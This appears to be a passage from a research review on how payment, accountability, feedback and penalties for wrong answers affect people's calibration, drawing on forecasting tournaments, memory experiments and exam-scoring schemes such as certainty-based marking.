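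Paying students for accurate predictions of their own endurance raised the predictions by about 24%, or 12 seconds, and actual times by about 8%, or 4 seconds. Women's predictions missed by about 10 seconds more with the incentive than without it. But the students had not been overconfident on average, and the evidence that payment made them overconfident is mixed, since regressions showed an increase but simpler tests showed none for the group as a whole. The students may also have treated their predictions as goals, aiming higher and then trying harder to reach them.

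A few studies found that payment helped. Krawczyk and Wilamowski cite work by Schraw and others (1993) in which incentives for accurate forecasts improved calibration. In an experiment by Hasselhorn and others (1987), 80 people predicted how many words they would recall from each of 12 lists, and half of them knew that the six most accurate would win extra money. People generally recalled more than they had predicted, but this underconfidence was smaller in the group offered money (15%) than in the other group (22%).

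That improvement may not reflect better self-knowledge. Bröder and colleagues point out that participants could have adjusted their recall to match their predictions, for instance by stopping once they reached the number they had predicted. A general increase in confidence would also look like better calibration in people who start out underconfident. Improved performance can also make calibration look better, as it did in two studies of paid exam predictions.

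In *Incentives to learn calibration*, Dargnies and Hollard (2009) tried to make people lose money for being miscalibrated. They gave 53 people a half-hour training session with 20 questions and a stake worth €20, with €1 at risk on each question. For each question, people saw a range certain to contain the answer and chose a narrower range within it. They lost money in proportion to the width of their range if it contained the answer, and the whole euro if it didn't. After every question, they saw everyone's ranges and earnings.

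The 53 trained people and 34 untrained people then answered ten new questions, giving for each a range that they were 90% sure contained the answer. The untrained group's ranges contained 4.81 of the ten answers on average and the trained group's contained 5.33, a difference that was not statistically significant. Men's median score rose by one answer, with weak statistical support (p = 0.089), and women's hardly changed. Because the training combined money with feedback and competition, the experiment could not have shown which one helped.

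The penalties also never rewarded people for giving ranges that contained the answer nine times in ten, though the training showed them which risks were worth taking. Someone who considered every value in the permitted range equally likely would lose the least, on average, by choosing a range half as wide, which would contain the answer only half the time.

Dargnies and Hollard afterward paid both groups to estimate how many of their ranges contained the answer. The untrained group guessed 8.04 of the ten 90% ranges, so they knew they had fallen short of nine but still overestimated their score by more than three.

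The table summarizes the main experiments. A dash means that there is no result for resolution.

| Experiment | Task | Payment rule | Gain or loss | Effect on calibration | Effect on resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lebreton and colleagues, paid for confidence | Compare the contrast of two patches | Matching probability | Both | Worse with gains, better with losses | Better with a stake than without |
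| Lebreton and colleagues, paid for choices | Same | Money for right choices | Both | Same direction, borderline significance | None |
| Hoven and colleagues, clinical study | Same | Points for right choices | Both | Confidence shifted, but no reliable change in overconfidence | None |
| Salem-Garcia and colleagues | Judge the direction of moving dots | Money for accurate confidence | Both | Higher confidence with gains than losses, less so for a computer's choices | — |
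| Bröder and colleagues, Experiment 1 | Predict recall of words | Linear | Gain or loss on each word | Overconfidence rose from 0.5 to 14 points | Better |
| Bröder and colleagues, Experiment 2 | Same | Linear | Gain or loss on each word | Overconfidence rose from 1 to 9 points | No significant change |
| Yates and others | General-knowledge quiz | Selling price of a bet on the answer | Gain | Worse for American students, unchanged for Taiwanese students | — |
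| Hasselhorn and others | Predict recall of word lists | Prize for the six most accurate | Gain | Underconfidence of 15% instead of 22% | — |
| Krawczyk and Wilamowski | Forecast results in bridge | Brier score, paid to three players per tournament | Gain | None | — |
| Amirkhanyan and colleagues | Predict time holding a weight | Larger donation for accuracy | Gain | Forecasts rose more than performance; mixed evidence of overconfidence | — |
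| Dargnies and Hollard | Give ranges for quiz answers | Penalties for wide or wrong ranges in earlier training | Loss | No significant change overall | — |

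## Accountability and feedback in laboratories and forecasting tournaments

People who earn nothing for accuracy may still try to be accurate if they expect to answer to someone for their judgments. In laboratory experiments, people's confidence sometimes matched their accuracy more closely when they expected to explain how they had reached a judgment (process accountability). In a ten-month forecasting experiment, people forecast more accurately when they answered for their results (outcome accountability). However, unlike the forecasters who answered for their process, they also regularly saw scores for their accuracy.

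### Explaining a judgment in a single session

Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, showed participants how real people had answered 16 items on a personality test and asked them to predict the same people's answers to 16 more. Some participants knew that their responses would be anonymous. The rest were told, either before or after they saw the test-takers' answers, that they would have to justify their responses to others. Those told beforehand formed more complex impressions of the test-takers, predicted their answers more accurately and had more appropriate confidence than participants in the other two groups.

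Timing mattered, which suggests that accountability changed how people took in the evidence. If it had only made them report less confidence to avoid embarrassment, late notice should have worked as well as early notice. But the early-notice group also predicted more accurately, which can by itself improve the match between confidence and accuracy.

Later experiments separated process from outcome accountability. Sluga's dissertation, *Hour of Judgment*, explains that experimenters usually create process accountability by telling people in advance that they will have to describe or defend their reasoning, in writing or in an interview. For outcome accountability, people either have to justify the result or learn that someone will evaluate them by it.

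In 1996 Siegel-Jacobs and Yates used this distinction in two experiments on judging other people's attitudes. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) reports that process accountability did not make these judgments more accurate, but improved calibration in one experiment and discrimination (another word for resolution) in the other. People who had to explain their process also used irrelevant information more often. The evidence for each benefit is weak because neither appeared in both experiments.

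Having to explain a judgment may help on only some tasks. De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, ran three experiments in which people made judgments from several cues. In some tasks the right answer was a weighted sum of the cues, as when a teacher adds up marks for reasoning and style. In others the cues interacted, as when good style earns marks only if the reasoning is sound. People who had to justify their process did better than those who had to justify their outcomes, but only on the additive tasks.

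De Langhe and colleagues attribute this to how people solve each kind of task. In an additive task, it helps to work out how much each cue matters and apply those weights consistently, and having to explain oneself encourages that. People solve interactive tasks better by remembering similar cases, and explaining doesn't improve memory.

These experiments compared process accountability with outcome accountability. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that people held accountable for their process could have done better only because accountability for outcomes made judgment worse. They therefore compared process accountability with no accountability, in experiments with 144 people in Berlin and 110 in Basel.

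Participants estimated how toxic bugs were from pictures that differed in four features, such as leg length and number of spots. They made 250 practice estimates, learned the correct value after each one and earned money for accuracy. People in the accountable group knew from the start that they would sometimes have to explain an estimate well enough for another person to reproduce it. They were asked to do this on 20 randomly chosen trials, after the estimate but before the confidence rating. In Berlin, they could also win a €50 voucher, with better odds if another person used their explanations to come close to their estimates.

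Explaining did not make people more accurate at judging new bugs. On a 50-unit scale, the typical error in Berlin was 6.2 units in the accountable group and 5.5 in the control group. In Basel, the errors were 6.2 and 5.8. Earlier findings had led Hoffmann and colleagues to expect an improvement in Basel because the task there was additive.

The researchers measured confidence by asking people how far off they thought each estimate was. People were slightly less confident just after explaining an estimate, but this doubt did not carry over to the next one. In the final test in Berlin, the accountable group expected to miss by 3.3 units and the control group by 3.4. The typical errors above give extra weight to large misses, so they are not strictly comparable with these expectations. Still, people who had explained their estimates judged their accuracy no more realistically than people who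 hadn't.

Several features of the experiment may have weakened the effect. Participants explained fewer than one in ten of their estimates, and everyone already had money and immediate feedback as reasons to improve. The explanations were mostly superficial, and participants who gave better ones were no more accurate.

Ruscio's *The role of complex thought in clinical prediction* reports an experiment with 112 people in which accountability improved confidence judgments under certain task conditions but was unrelated to accuracy.

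### When people criticize their own reasoning

In a 1999 review, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thought only under certain conditions. People must learn that they are accountable before they form an opinion, and they must expect an audience that

- has views they don't know;
- wants an accurate judgment;
- cares how they reached it and has no stake in a particular answer;
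- is reasonably well informed; and
- has a legitimate reason to ask.

The theory behind these conditions, as Sluga describes it, assumes that people want to win approval and save mental effort. If they know what the audience thinks, they can do both by agreeing with it. If they don't know, they have to anticipate objections, so they consider more sides of the question. If they have already committed themselves, they look for reasons they were right.

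Tetlock tested parts of this theory in the 1980s. When people had to discuss controversial social issues with an audience whose opinion they knew, they moved toward that opinion. When they did not know the audience's opinion, their private notes showed more complex thinking. In another experiment, accountability stopped people from giving too much weight to the evidence they saw first, but only if they learned they were accountable before they began weighing the evidence.

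The evidence that late accountability makes people defensive is weaker. Simonson and Staw found in 1992 that accountability can make people more committed to a failing course of action, but Sluga notes that a later attempt to replicate this effect failed.

Suppose Ruth's manager asks her on Friday to defend the verdicts she gave on Monday. According to this theory, she will look for evidence that she was right and may become more confident in her errors. If the manager had told her on Monday morning that an expert would ask about her reasoning, she might have looked for weaknesses in it while she could still change her mind. Even then, she could have found only the weaknesses she knew how to recognize.

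### Ten months of geopolitical forecasting

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, tested accountability over a much longer period. Their experiment was part of a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. From August 2014 to June 2015, the 1,850 participants forecast events such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile. They could choose from 137 questions and revise their forecasts until a question closed. About a third worked alone and the rest in teams.

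All 1,850 first took a 90-minute online course. It taught them, for example, to check how often similar events had happened before and to review their past mistakes. Chang and colleagues then randomly assigned them to three kinds of accountability:

- **Outcome:** forecasters answered only for their accuracy. They received a Brier score whenever one of their questions was resolved, about three times a month, and could see how they ranked.
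- **Process:** forecasters answered only for how they made their forecasts. Each month they received a process score out of 100.
- **Hybrid:** accuracy and process counted equally, and forecasters received both scores.

Half of the process score came from behaviors that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often, reading news stories and including links in written explanations. The other half came from forecasters outside the experiment, who rated how useful the explanations were and how well they applied what the course taught.

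Chang and colleagues compared the conditions by averaging all the forecasts in each one and scoring the average. They also compared outcome accountability with no accountability among people who had joined the tournament by another route.

| Comparison | Accountability | Brier score of the averaged forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | Outcome | 0.277 |
| Main experiment | Hybrid | 0.297 |
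| Main experiment | Process | 0.330 |
| Separate comparison | Outcome | 0.282 |
| Separate comparison | None | 0.411 |

These scores run from 0 to 2, so halving them makes them comparable with Ruth's. A forecaster who gave every yes-or-no question a 50% chance would score 0.5 before halving.

Outcome accountability produced more accurate averaged forecasts than process accountability. The advantage was less certain for individual forecasters. Their Brier scores were 0.018 better under outcome accountability, but the difference was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when Chang and colleagues measured each error by its size instead of its square. The two groups did about equally well on early questions, but the outcome group did better on later ones. Individuals in the hybrid group did as well as those in the outcome group throughout.

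Process accountability had a different benefit. When other forecasters read an explanation from the process group, they changed their own forecast 10.6% of the time, compared with 9.9% for the hybrid group and 8.2% for the outcome group. About 85% of these changes were improvements, whichever group wrote the explanation.

Chang and colleagues had expected this pattern. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a batter, because it offers no advice on how to succeed. But in a changing world, the available advice may be incomplete. People who answer only for results are free to try other methods and keep the ones that work, although this takes time.

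### What else differed between the groups

The gap between 0.282 and 0.411 is the largest in the experiment but also the hardest to interpret. The unaccountable forecasters received no feedback on their process or results, while the outcome group received accuracy scores and a short version of the training. The difference could come from being accountable, learning one's scores, or both.

It is also unclear whether people were randomly assigned to the unaccountable group. Chang and colleagues write in one place that they randomly assigned people to this group or its comparison group, but elsewhere that assignment to the unaccountable group was not random and the groups were not well matched. If more committed forecasters ended up in the outcome group, that group might have done better even without accountability.

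Training probably explains little of the gap. In the main experiment, an additional group was held accountable for outcomes but did not take the course. Its averaged forecasts scored 0.269, slightly better than the trained group's 0.277, though the difference could be due to chance.

Feedback also complicates the comparison between process and outcome accountability. Process forecasters learned how each question turned out, but they received a breakdown of their Brier scores only after the season ended. They could have kept their own records, but the outcome group had its scores and rankings calculated for it. The gap between the groups may have grown because accountability for outcomes helps people learn, or because regular accuracy scores do.

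Members of the hybrid group spent effort on their process scores and still did as well individually as the outcome group, so having to explain oneself does not seem to harm accuracy. But unlike the process group, they both answered for their accuracy and saw their Brier scores, so comparing these two groups can't separate the effects of the two differences. To do that, an experimenter would have to show process forecasters their Brier scores while still evaluating them only on process.

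Another difficulty is that the main results concern averaged forecasts, which can improve even if nobody's judgment does. Suppose two people give an event a 90% and a 50% chance, and it happens. On the scale from 0 to 1, they score 0.01 and 0.25, or 0.13 on average. Their averaged forecast, 70%, scores 0.09. For squared errors, there is a general rule:

Score of the average forecast = average individual score − variance of the forecasts

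The variance here is 0.2² = 0.04, which accounts for the difference. If the members of two groups are equally accurate individually, the group whose members disagree more will produce a better average. Process forecasters all worked toward the same guidelines. If this made their forecasts more alike, it would help explain why they trailed by 0.053 when averaged but only by about 0.018 individually, although the two analyses weighted the forecasts differently.

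Averaged forecasts also tend to be too cautious, because each person holds only part of the available information. Other researchers on the same project corrected this by moving averaged forecasts closer to 0% or 100%. A group of slightly overconfident people could therefore have a better-calibrated average than a calibrated group. Chang and colleagues did not report calibration and resolution separately for each kind of accountability, so their results cannot show whether accountability improved forecasters' knowledge of their own accuracy.

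### Forecasters who were nearly calibrated

Earlier years of the same tournament provide better evidence about calibration. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analyzed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made over three years. Forecasters who made enough forecasts received $150 to $250 a year, plus a bonus for returning. Pay did not depend on accuracy, but forecasters received Brier scores and appeared on leaderboards.

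For each question, Moore and colleagues took the outcome a forecaster thought most likely and compared its stated probability with how often such outcomes occurred. On average, forecasters were 65.4% confident and right 63.3% of the time, which made them overconfident by 2.1 percentage points, although the paper's summary gives the figure as 3%. A review of earlier studies had found average overconfidence of 9 points, and Tetlock's long-running study of political experts had found 12.

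Moore and colleagues had randomly assigned people to work alone or in a team, with or without an hour of training in probability.

| Forecasters | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| In a team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| In a team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

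Among people who worked alone, training lowered confidence by 1.4 points and raised accuracy by 0.8, which reduced overconfidence. Teamwork also reduced overconfidence, because it raised accuracy more than it raised confidence.

Some errors were much larger than the averages suggest. Forecasters claimed complete certainty in 7.8% of their forecasts, and these came true only 84% of the time. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time. Certainty was especially risky soon after a question opened, when there was still time for events to change.

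Feedback does not seem to explain the forecasters' good calibration, because they were well calibrated from the start. In the first month, they were 59% confident and 57% correct. People with two or three years of experience were also no better calibrated than people with one.

The forecasters' remaining overconfidence may have been too small for them to notice. The average forecaster answered 65 questions. Someone with average confidence would expect to get about 42.5 right and would actually get about 41, while luck alone typically moves the total by about four in either direction. Ruth's error would be much easier to see, because after 65 verdicts she would expect 58 or 59 to be right and find that only 45 or 46 were. Feedback could therefore help her a great deal, even though it did little for people who began close to calibration.

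The study also cannot show that scoring caused the good calibration, since every forecaster received scores. Moore and colleagues suggest other reasons for it. The forecasters were unusually well educated and motivated, and unlike pundits, they had little to gain from bold predictions. They also had to give a probability for every possible outcome, which discourages people from focusing on a single one.

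### What training added

In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) examined the tournament's first two years in more detail and found that training in probability improved both calibration and resolution. The training took about 45 minutes. It warned people against overconfidence but also taught them forecasting methods, such as starting from how often similar events occur, averaging several estimates and extending past trends.

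The gains from training were modest. Among people who worked alone in the first year, training improved the average Brier score from 0.44 to 0.40 in a question's first week and from 0.31 to 0.29 in its last week. In the second year, trained teams did no better than untrained teams in the first or last week, although they were ahead in between.

The evidence was stronger for resolution than for calibration, whereas one would expect a mere warning about overconfidence to improve calibration more. A forecaster who looks up how rarely governments fall within three months has a good reason to be more confident about some questions than others.

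However, resolution in a forecasting tournament depends on people's knowledge of the world as well as their self-knowledge. People who know more can be confident, and right, about more questions. The training may therefore have made participants better forecasters without improving their ability to detect their own errors.

Mellers and colleagues placed the "superforecasters", the most accurate 2% in the first year, together in elite teams. In the second year, the superforecasters had better calibration and resolution than anyone else, and made an average of 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for members of regular teams. Because the researchers had chosen them for their skill, the comparison cannot show how much working in elite teams improved their forecasts.

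Mellers and colleagues' randomized training improved individual forecasts, but training had no effect on the averaged forecasts that Chang and colleagues studied. Averaging may also explain part of this difference. When training makes individuals less overconfident, their average forecast becomes more cautious, and it was probably too cautious already.

### Feedback on confidence itself

Moore and colleagues describe two earlier attempts to train people to judge their own accuracy. In a 1980 study, people received 45 minutes of calibration training followed by 22 hour-long test sessions. A 2000 study used six two-hour sessions. Both kinds of training reduced overconfidence somewhat, but the benefits faded and did not carry over well to other tasks.

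More recently, researchers have disputed whether such training can improve resolution. In 2019 Carpenter and others trained 61 people on a perceptual task over eight sessions. About half received feedback and rewards for their confidence ratings, and the rest for their choices. Feedback on confidence improved calibration, including on a memory task they had not practiced. It also raised metacognitive efficiency, which is resolution relative to task performance.

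In 2022 Rouy and others identified two problems with that experiment. Participants earned no rewards in the first session, so their later improvement may have come from the introduction of rewards. The instructions for the confidence scale also did not match how the experimenters calculated the reward, so participants could have improved by learning what the ratings were supposed to mean. Rouy and others corrected both problems in a new, preregistered experiment and found moderate evidence that training had no effect on metacognitive performance.

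Also in 2022, Haddara and Rahnev tested simpler feedback in two experiments with 518 people. After each choice in a perceptual task, about half of the participants learned whether they had been right. This feedback made their confidence better calibrated and reduced their tendency to favor one response. But even after seven days of practice, it made them no better at the task or at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

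The larger study and the corrected replication are both evidence against the idea that feedback readily improves resolution. Both are compatible with feedback improving calibration, which requires much less information. If Ruth learns that 70 of her 100 verdicts were right, she can start saying 70% every time and become as well calibrated as Owen. To become like Iris, she also has to find out what her 30 errors had in common, which a list of results does not explain. Errors in a perceptual task may have nothing in common if they come from random noise in what people see. Evaluators' errors are more likely to follow a pattern, such as trusting answers that cite sources, so feedback that includes explanations might help evaluators more than these experiments suggest.

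### Why the laboratory and the tournament disagree

The experiments disagree partly because they measured different things. Tetlock and Kim found more appropriate confidence, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found better calibration in one experiment and better resolution in the other, and de Langhe and colleagues found more accurate judgments. Chang and colleagues' clearest result was about the accuracy of averaged forecasts. Process accountability could improve individuals' calibration and still make their averaged forecast less accurate.

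The studies also used different comparison groups. De Langhe and colleagues compared process accountability with outcome accountability and found it better on some tasks, while Hoffmann and colleagues compared it with no accountability and found it no better. In Hoffmann's experiments, everyone learned the right answer after every estimate and earned money for accuracy, so the accountable group had little additional reason to improve. In the tournament, forecasters held accountable for their process had less information about their accuracy than those held accountable for outcomes. In both cases, accurate feedback may have mattered more than having to explain oneself.

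Process accountability in the tournament may also have encouraged conformity. Lerner and Tetlock's conditions require an audience with unknown views, but process forecasters had learned the guidelines and seen examples of explanations that raters liked. In every group, forecasters who reported using the guidelines more often were more accurate. Yet the process group, which had the most reason to report using them, was the least accurate of the three. Some of its members may have concentrated on writing explanations that would score well. Tetlock and Mellers had warned that process accountability can lead analysts to focus on convincing superiors that their methods are rigorous.

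The tournament suited outcome accountability because its questions had clear answers, usually within months, and Chang and colleagues adjusted individual scores for the difficulty of the questions people chose. Tetlock and Mellers argue that in ordinary intelligence work, managers could raise their analysts' accuracy scores by giving them more easy predictions or reclassifying errors as "almost right". They cite division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, who received bonuses only if earnings rose each year. The managers produced steady growth by changing when they shipped goods and paid for services, at a cost to the company.

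Accountability that works in an experiment may also fail in an ordinary workplace. *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* reports on 3,266 managers who rated 17,149 employees at one company. An accountability intervention did not detectably reduce the gap between the ratings of White and racial-minority employees, although similar wording changed people's decisions in an online experiment. The study measured gaps in ratings rather than confidence, but it tested a form of accountability that employers might adopt.

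## Exams and memory tests in which people may decline to answer

A witness who doesn't remember the color of a car can say so instead of guessing. Letting people abstain can make the answers they give more reliable without requiring them to state a probability. In memory experiments, people abstain more when the penalty for errors is larger, but their answers become more reliable only if they can tell which ones are likely to be wrong.

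### How people decide whether to answer

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, divide the decision whether to answer into three steps. A person retrieves the best answer she can find, judges how likely it is to be right (monitoring), and gives it only if that probability meets her criterion, the lowest probability at which she is willing to answer. Her criterion depends on what she gains from a right answer and loses from a wrong one.

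Declining to answer affects accuracy and quantity differently. Accuracy is the percentage of a person's answers that are correct, and quantity is the percentage of all the questions that the person answers correctly. If five people were at a meeting and a witness names three of them, her accuracy is 100% and her quantity is 60%. If she also names someone who wasn't there, her accuracy falls to 75% and her quantity stays at 60%.

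Koriat and Goldsmith simulated a person whose best answers are right half the time. Her confidence takes 11 values from 0 to 100%, each equally often. The table compares a perfectly calibrated version of this person with one who is right half the time at every confidence level.

| Criterion | Questions answered | Accuracy, calibrated | Quantity, calibrated | Accuracy, no resolution | Quantity, no resolution |
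|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 55% | 75% | 41% | 50% | 27% |
| 80% | 27% | 90% | 25% | 50% | 14% |
| 90% | 18% | 95% | 17% | 50% | 9% |

The person without resolution loses right answers by withholding and gains no accuracy. As the criterion rises, the calibrated person loses more right answers for each point of accuracy gained. Withholding every answer below 50% confidence raises accuracy by 25 points and lowers quantity by 9, because most of those answers were wrong. Raising the criterion from 50% to 90% adds another 20 points of accuracy but lowers quantity by another 24. Someone with perfect resolution would be certain of every right answer and have zero confidence in every wrong one, so she could reach 100% accuracy without losing any right answers.

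### What a larger penalty changes

To test the model, Koriat and Goldsmith gave 71 students at the University of Haifa the same 60 general-knowledge questions twice. The first time, students were unpaid and had to answer every question and rate their confidence. The second time, they could skip questions, and each right answer earned one shekel (about 50 cents). A wrong answer cost one shekel in one group and ten in the other. Some students wrote their own answers and others chose from five options.

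| Format | Right when students had to answer | Accuracy, 1-shekel penalty | Quantity, 1-shekel penalty | Accuracy, 10-shekel penalty | Quantity, 10-shekel penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers | 46.7% | 76.4% | 38.0% | 88.1% | 38.5% |
| Five options | 63.5% | 84.4% | 47.3% | 91.1% | 43.6% |

Koriat and Goldsmith estimate that the larger penalty raised accuracy from 81.4% to 88.7% and lowered quantity from 44.6% to 39.1%. These figures adjust for the fact that the students who faced it had known more to begin with, which made the drop in quantity look small before the adjustment.

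The researchers estimated each student's criterion as the confidence level that best separated the answers given from those withheld. It averaged 61% with the small penalty and 84% with the large one. Someone maximizing expected winnings would have used 50% and 91%, so the students adjusted in the right direction but not far enough. The rules may have encouraged risk-taking, because nobody had to pay a net loss and a student already in debt could therefore guess without losing money. Under the large penalty, students who wrote their own answers averaged about 23 right answers and 2.5 wrong ones, so their fines roughly canceled their winnings.

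The penalties did not improve students' answers, since only about 1% of the answers changed between the two tests. There is also no sign that the penalties improved monitoring. The confidence ratings students gave on the first test, before any money was at stake, correctly predicted 92% of their later decisions to answer or skip. The larger penalty apparently made students apply a stricter cutoff to the confidence they already had.

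In earlier experiments, published in 1994, Koriat and Goldsmith tried a harsher incentive, under which one wrong answer forfeited all of a person's winnings. A quarter of the participants made no errors. Allowing people to skip questions under a moderate penalty had raised accuracy by 19 points and lowered quantity by 3 points. The threat of losing everything raised accuracy by another 15 points but lowered quantity by 13 points.

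### Questions that mislead people

In a second experiment, with 30 students, Koriat and Goldsmith included deceptive questions, which tend to produce confident errors. For example, many people say that the capital of Australia is Sydney instead of Canberra. Resolution, measured by gamma, was 0.90 on standard questions but only 0.26 on the deceptive ones. Students could again skip questions, and they lost as much for a wrong answer as they earned for a right one.

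The deceptive questions were also harder, which could have explained a difference in accuracy. Koriat and Goldsmith therefore created a third set by mixing some of the standard questions with very difficult ones. Students knew about as many answers on this set as on the deceptive set.

| Questions | Right when students had to answer | Accuracy when they could skip | Quantity when they could skip |
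|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.9% | 75.0% | 22.3% |
| Deceptive | 11.8% | 21.0% | 7.6% |
| Standard and difficult, mixed | 11.2% | 63.0% | 8.6% |

Students required similar levels of confidence before answering standard and deceptive questions (68% and 63%), so they were not careless with the deceptive ones. They withheld answers they doubted, but they did not doubt wrong answers such as Sydney for the capital of Australia. About four in five of the answers they chose to give to deceptive questions were wrong, although they needed 50% accuracy to break even.

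Similarly, a larger penalty for errors would make an evaluator of AI answers withhold more of the verdicts she already doubts, including some correct ones, but she would still make her most confident errors.

### Exams that penalize wrong answers

Many multiple-choice exams deduct marks for wrong answers to discourage guessing. The usual penalty, known as formula scoring, makes a blind guess worth nothing on average. With five options, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses a quarter of a point, so a blind guess is worth 1/5 − 4/5 × 1/4 = 0. A student who can rule out two options and guesses among the other three expects to gain 1/3 − 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6 of a point.

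In *To Guess or Not to Guess* (1993), Budescu and Bar-Hillel conclude that someone who wants the highest expected score never does better by skipping a question. Instructions not to guess can therefore lower the scores of people who follow them. NCME's *Formula Scoring of Multiple-choice Tests* (2025) describes psychometrician Frederick Davis's 1967 objection that students who ignored such instructions were likely to outscore equally able students who followed them.

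If skipping never raises the expected score, blank answers must partly reflect something other than knowledge, such as a dislike of risk. Baldiga (2014), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, tested this by giving 406 people practice questions from a US college-admissions test in history. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty for wrong answers, but when there was one, women skipped significantly more questions than men. Baldiga found no difference between women and men in knowledge or confidence, and differences in attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap. Among people with equal knowledge, those who skipped questions scored significantly worse.

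A much larger study, *Brave Boys and Play-It-Safe Girls* (Iriberri and Rey-Biel, 2019), analyzed 9,906 tests from a mathematics contest in Madrid for students aged 10 to 17. Each test had 25 questions. A right answer earned 5 points and a wrong one nothing. Skipping earned nothing on the first 13 questions and 1 point on the last 12. With five options, a blind guess was also worth 1 point on average, so guessing was again no worse than skipping.

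Girls skipped 0.17 standard deviations more than boys on the first 13 questions, even though answering those could not lower their scores. The gap grew by another 0.14 standard deviations when skipping earned a point, and girls fell about 10 places further behind in rankings of roughly 1,000 students. The difference was greatest among the strongest and the oldest students.

Iriberri and Rey-Biel attribute most of the gap to risk aversion, but they measured risk aversion by asking students after the test how sure they had needed to be before answering when skipping was worth a point. That is close to asking about the behavior they wanted to explain. A girl who said she needed to be nearly certain may have disliked risk, misunderstood the odds or thought that guessing was wrong.

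A general dislike of risk does not seem to fully explain why men and women differ in how many exam questions they leave blank. *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests* reports that on Turkey's university entrance exam, women skipped significantly more questions than men in the quantitative track but not in other tracks. Within that track, the gap was larger in mathematics and reversed in literature. If women simply disliked risk more, they should have skipped more questions in both subjects, unless men and women differed in their knowledge of them. Confidence in a particular subject may therefore matter too.

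Larger rewards can also widen the gap. The International Economic Association's *Gender and task rewards in exams* describes university applicants for whom some subjects counted more than others. In the subjects that counted more, women skipped more questions, by 13% of the average number, and their results fell relative to men's.

Researchers disagree about how much penalties hurt women's scores. Akyol, Key and Krishna (2016), in *Hit or Miss?*, also studied the Turkish exam and found that women and high-ability students were more risk-averse. Iriberri and Rey-Biel report that Akyol and colleagues considered the effect on scores small, and that Funk and Perrone (2016) found no harm to women in a university economics course. But when Chile removed penalties from its university entrance exam, the gender gap in skipped questions shrank. Coffman and Klinowski (2020), in *The impact of penalties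 for wrong answers on the gender gap*, found that gaps in scores narrowed too, mainly among high performers.

Without penalties for wrong answers, lucky guesses look like knowledge. Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Attali (2004), in *Scoring and Keying Multiple Choice Tests*, still prefer to count right answers, and they call penalties "irrational" and say they don't solve the guessing problem. *Efficient Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, from the Paris School of Economics, reports simulations in which encouraging everyone to answer was efficient only on tests with more than about 80 questions. Both methods needed about 30% more questions than an efficient scoring rule to measure ability equally well.

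Another option is elimination testing, which lets students show partial knowledge by crossing out the options they believe are wrong. Compared with penalties for wrong answers, it reduced the percentage of students who left any question blank by 28% on average, according to *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments*.

The exam results make it harder to treat abstention as a sign of doubt. Two evaluators with the same knowledge and confidence may decline to judge different numbers of cases because one dislikes risk more. If their employer starts fining them for errors, that difference could grow even though neither has learned anything about her own accuracy.

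### Marking students on their certainty

Certainty-based marking asks students to choose one of three levels of certainty for each answer. Gardner-Medwin and Curtin (2006), in *Certainty-based marking at UCL and Imperial College*, trace the method to a project that several London physiology departments began 12 years earlier. It is now available in Moodle, an online learning platform. Moodle's *Using certainty-based marking* gives the marks:

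| Certainty | Mark if right | Mark if wrong | Best choice when the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Below 67% |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 67% to 80% |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | Above 80% |

The thresholds follow from the marks. If a student believes her answer is right with probability *p*, she expects *p* marks at level 1, 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 2 at level 2, and 3*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 9*p* − 6 at level 3. Level 2 becomes better than level 1 when *p* is above two-thirds, and level 3 becomes better than level 2 when *p* is above 0.8. She therefore cannot raise her expected mark by overstating or understating her certainty.

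Ruth and her three colleagues, who all get 70 verdicts out of 100 right, would earn very different totals under this scheme.

| Evaluator | Certainty chosen | Marks from 100 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 3 on all 100 | 30 |
| Owen | 2 on all 100 | 80 |
| Petra | 3 on 50, 1 on 50 | 50 |
| Iris | 3 on 50, 1 on 50 | 130 |

Ruth would expect 210 marks and get 30, a gap she could hardly miss. The gap was easier to miss under the quadratic rule, where she expected $9.10 and got $7.50. She could raise her total to 80 marks by choosing level 2 every time, but to reach 130 she would have to learn which verdicts to doubt.

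University College London has used the scheme in high-stakes exams. Gardner-Medwin (2006), in *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking*, lists 17 medical exams, each with 250 to 300 true-or-false questions and more than 300 students. The scheme's advocates write in The Physiological Society's *Confidence-Based Marking* that it measures students' knowledge more reliably than counting right answers does, because it gives less weight to uncertain answers, which are often a matter of luck. But the scheme can make an exam more reliable even if students' self-knowledge never improves.

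The advocates also report no gender bias among students who have practiced with the scheme. Consistent with this, *Negatively-Marked MCQ Assessments That Reward Partial Knowledge Do Not Introduce Gender Bias* reports that first-year university men outscored women on an admissions test without penalties, but not significantly when students also rated their confidence. The University of Nottingham's *Certainty based marking* nevertheless warns teachers that negative marks may disadvantage students who dislike risk.

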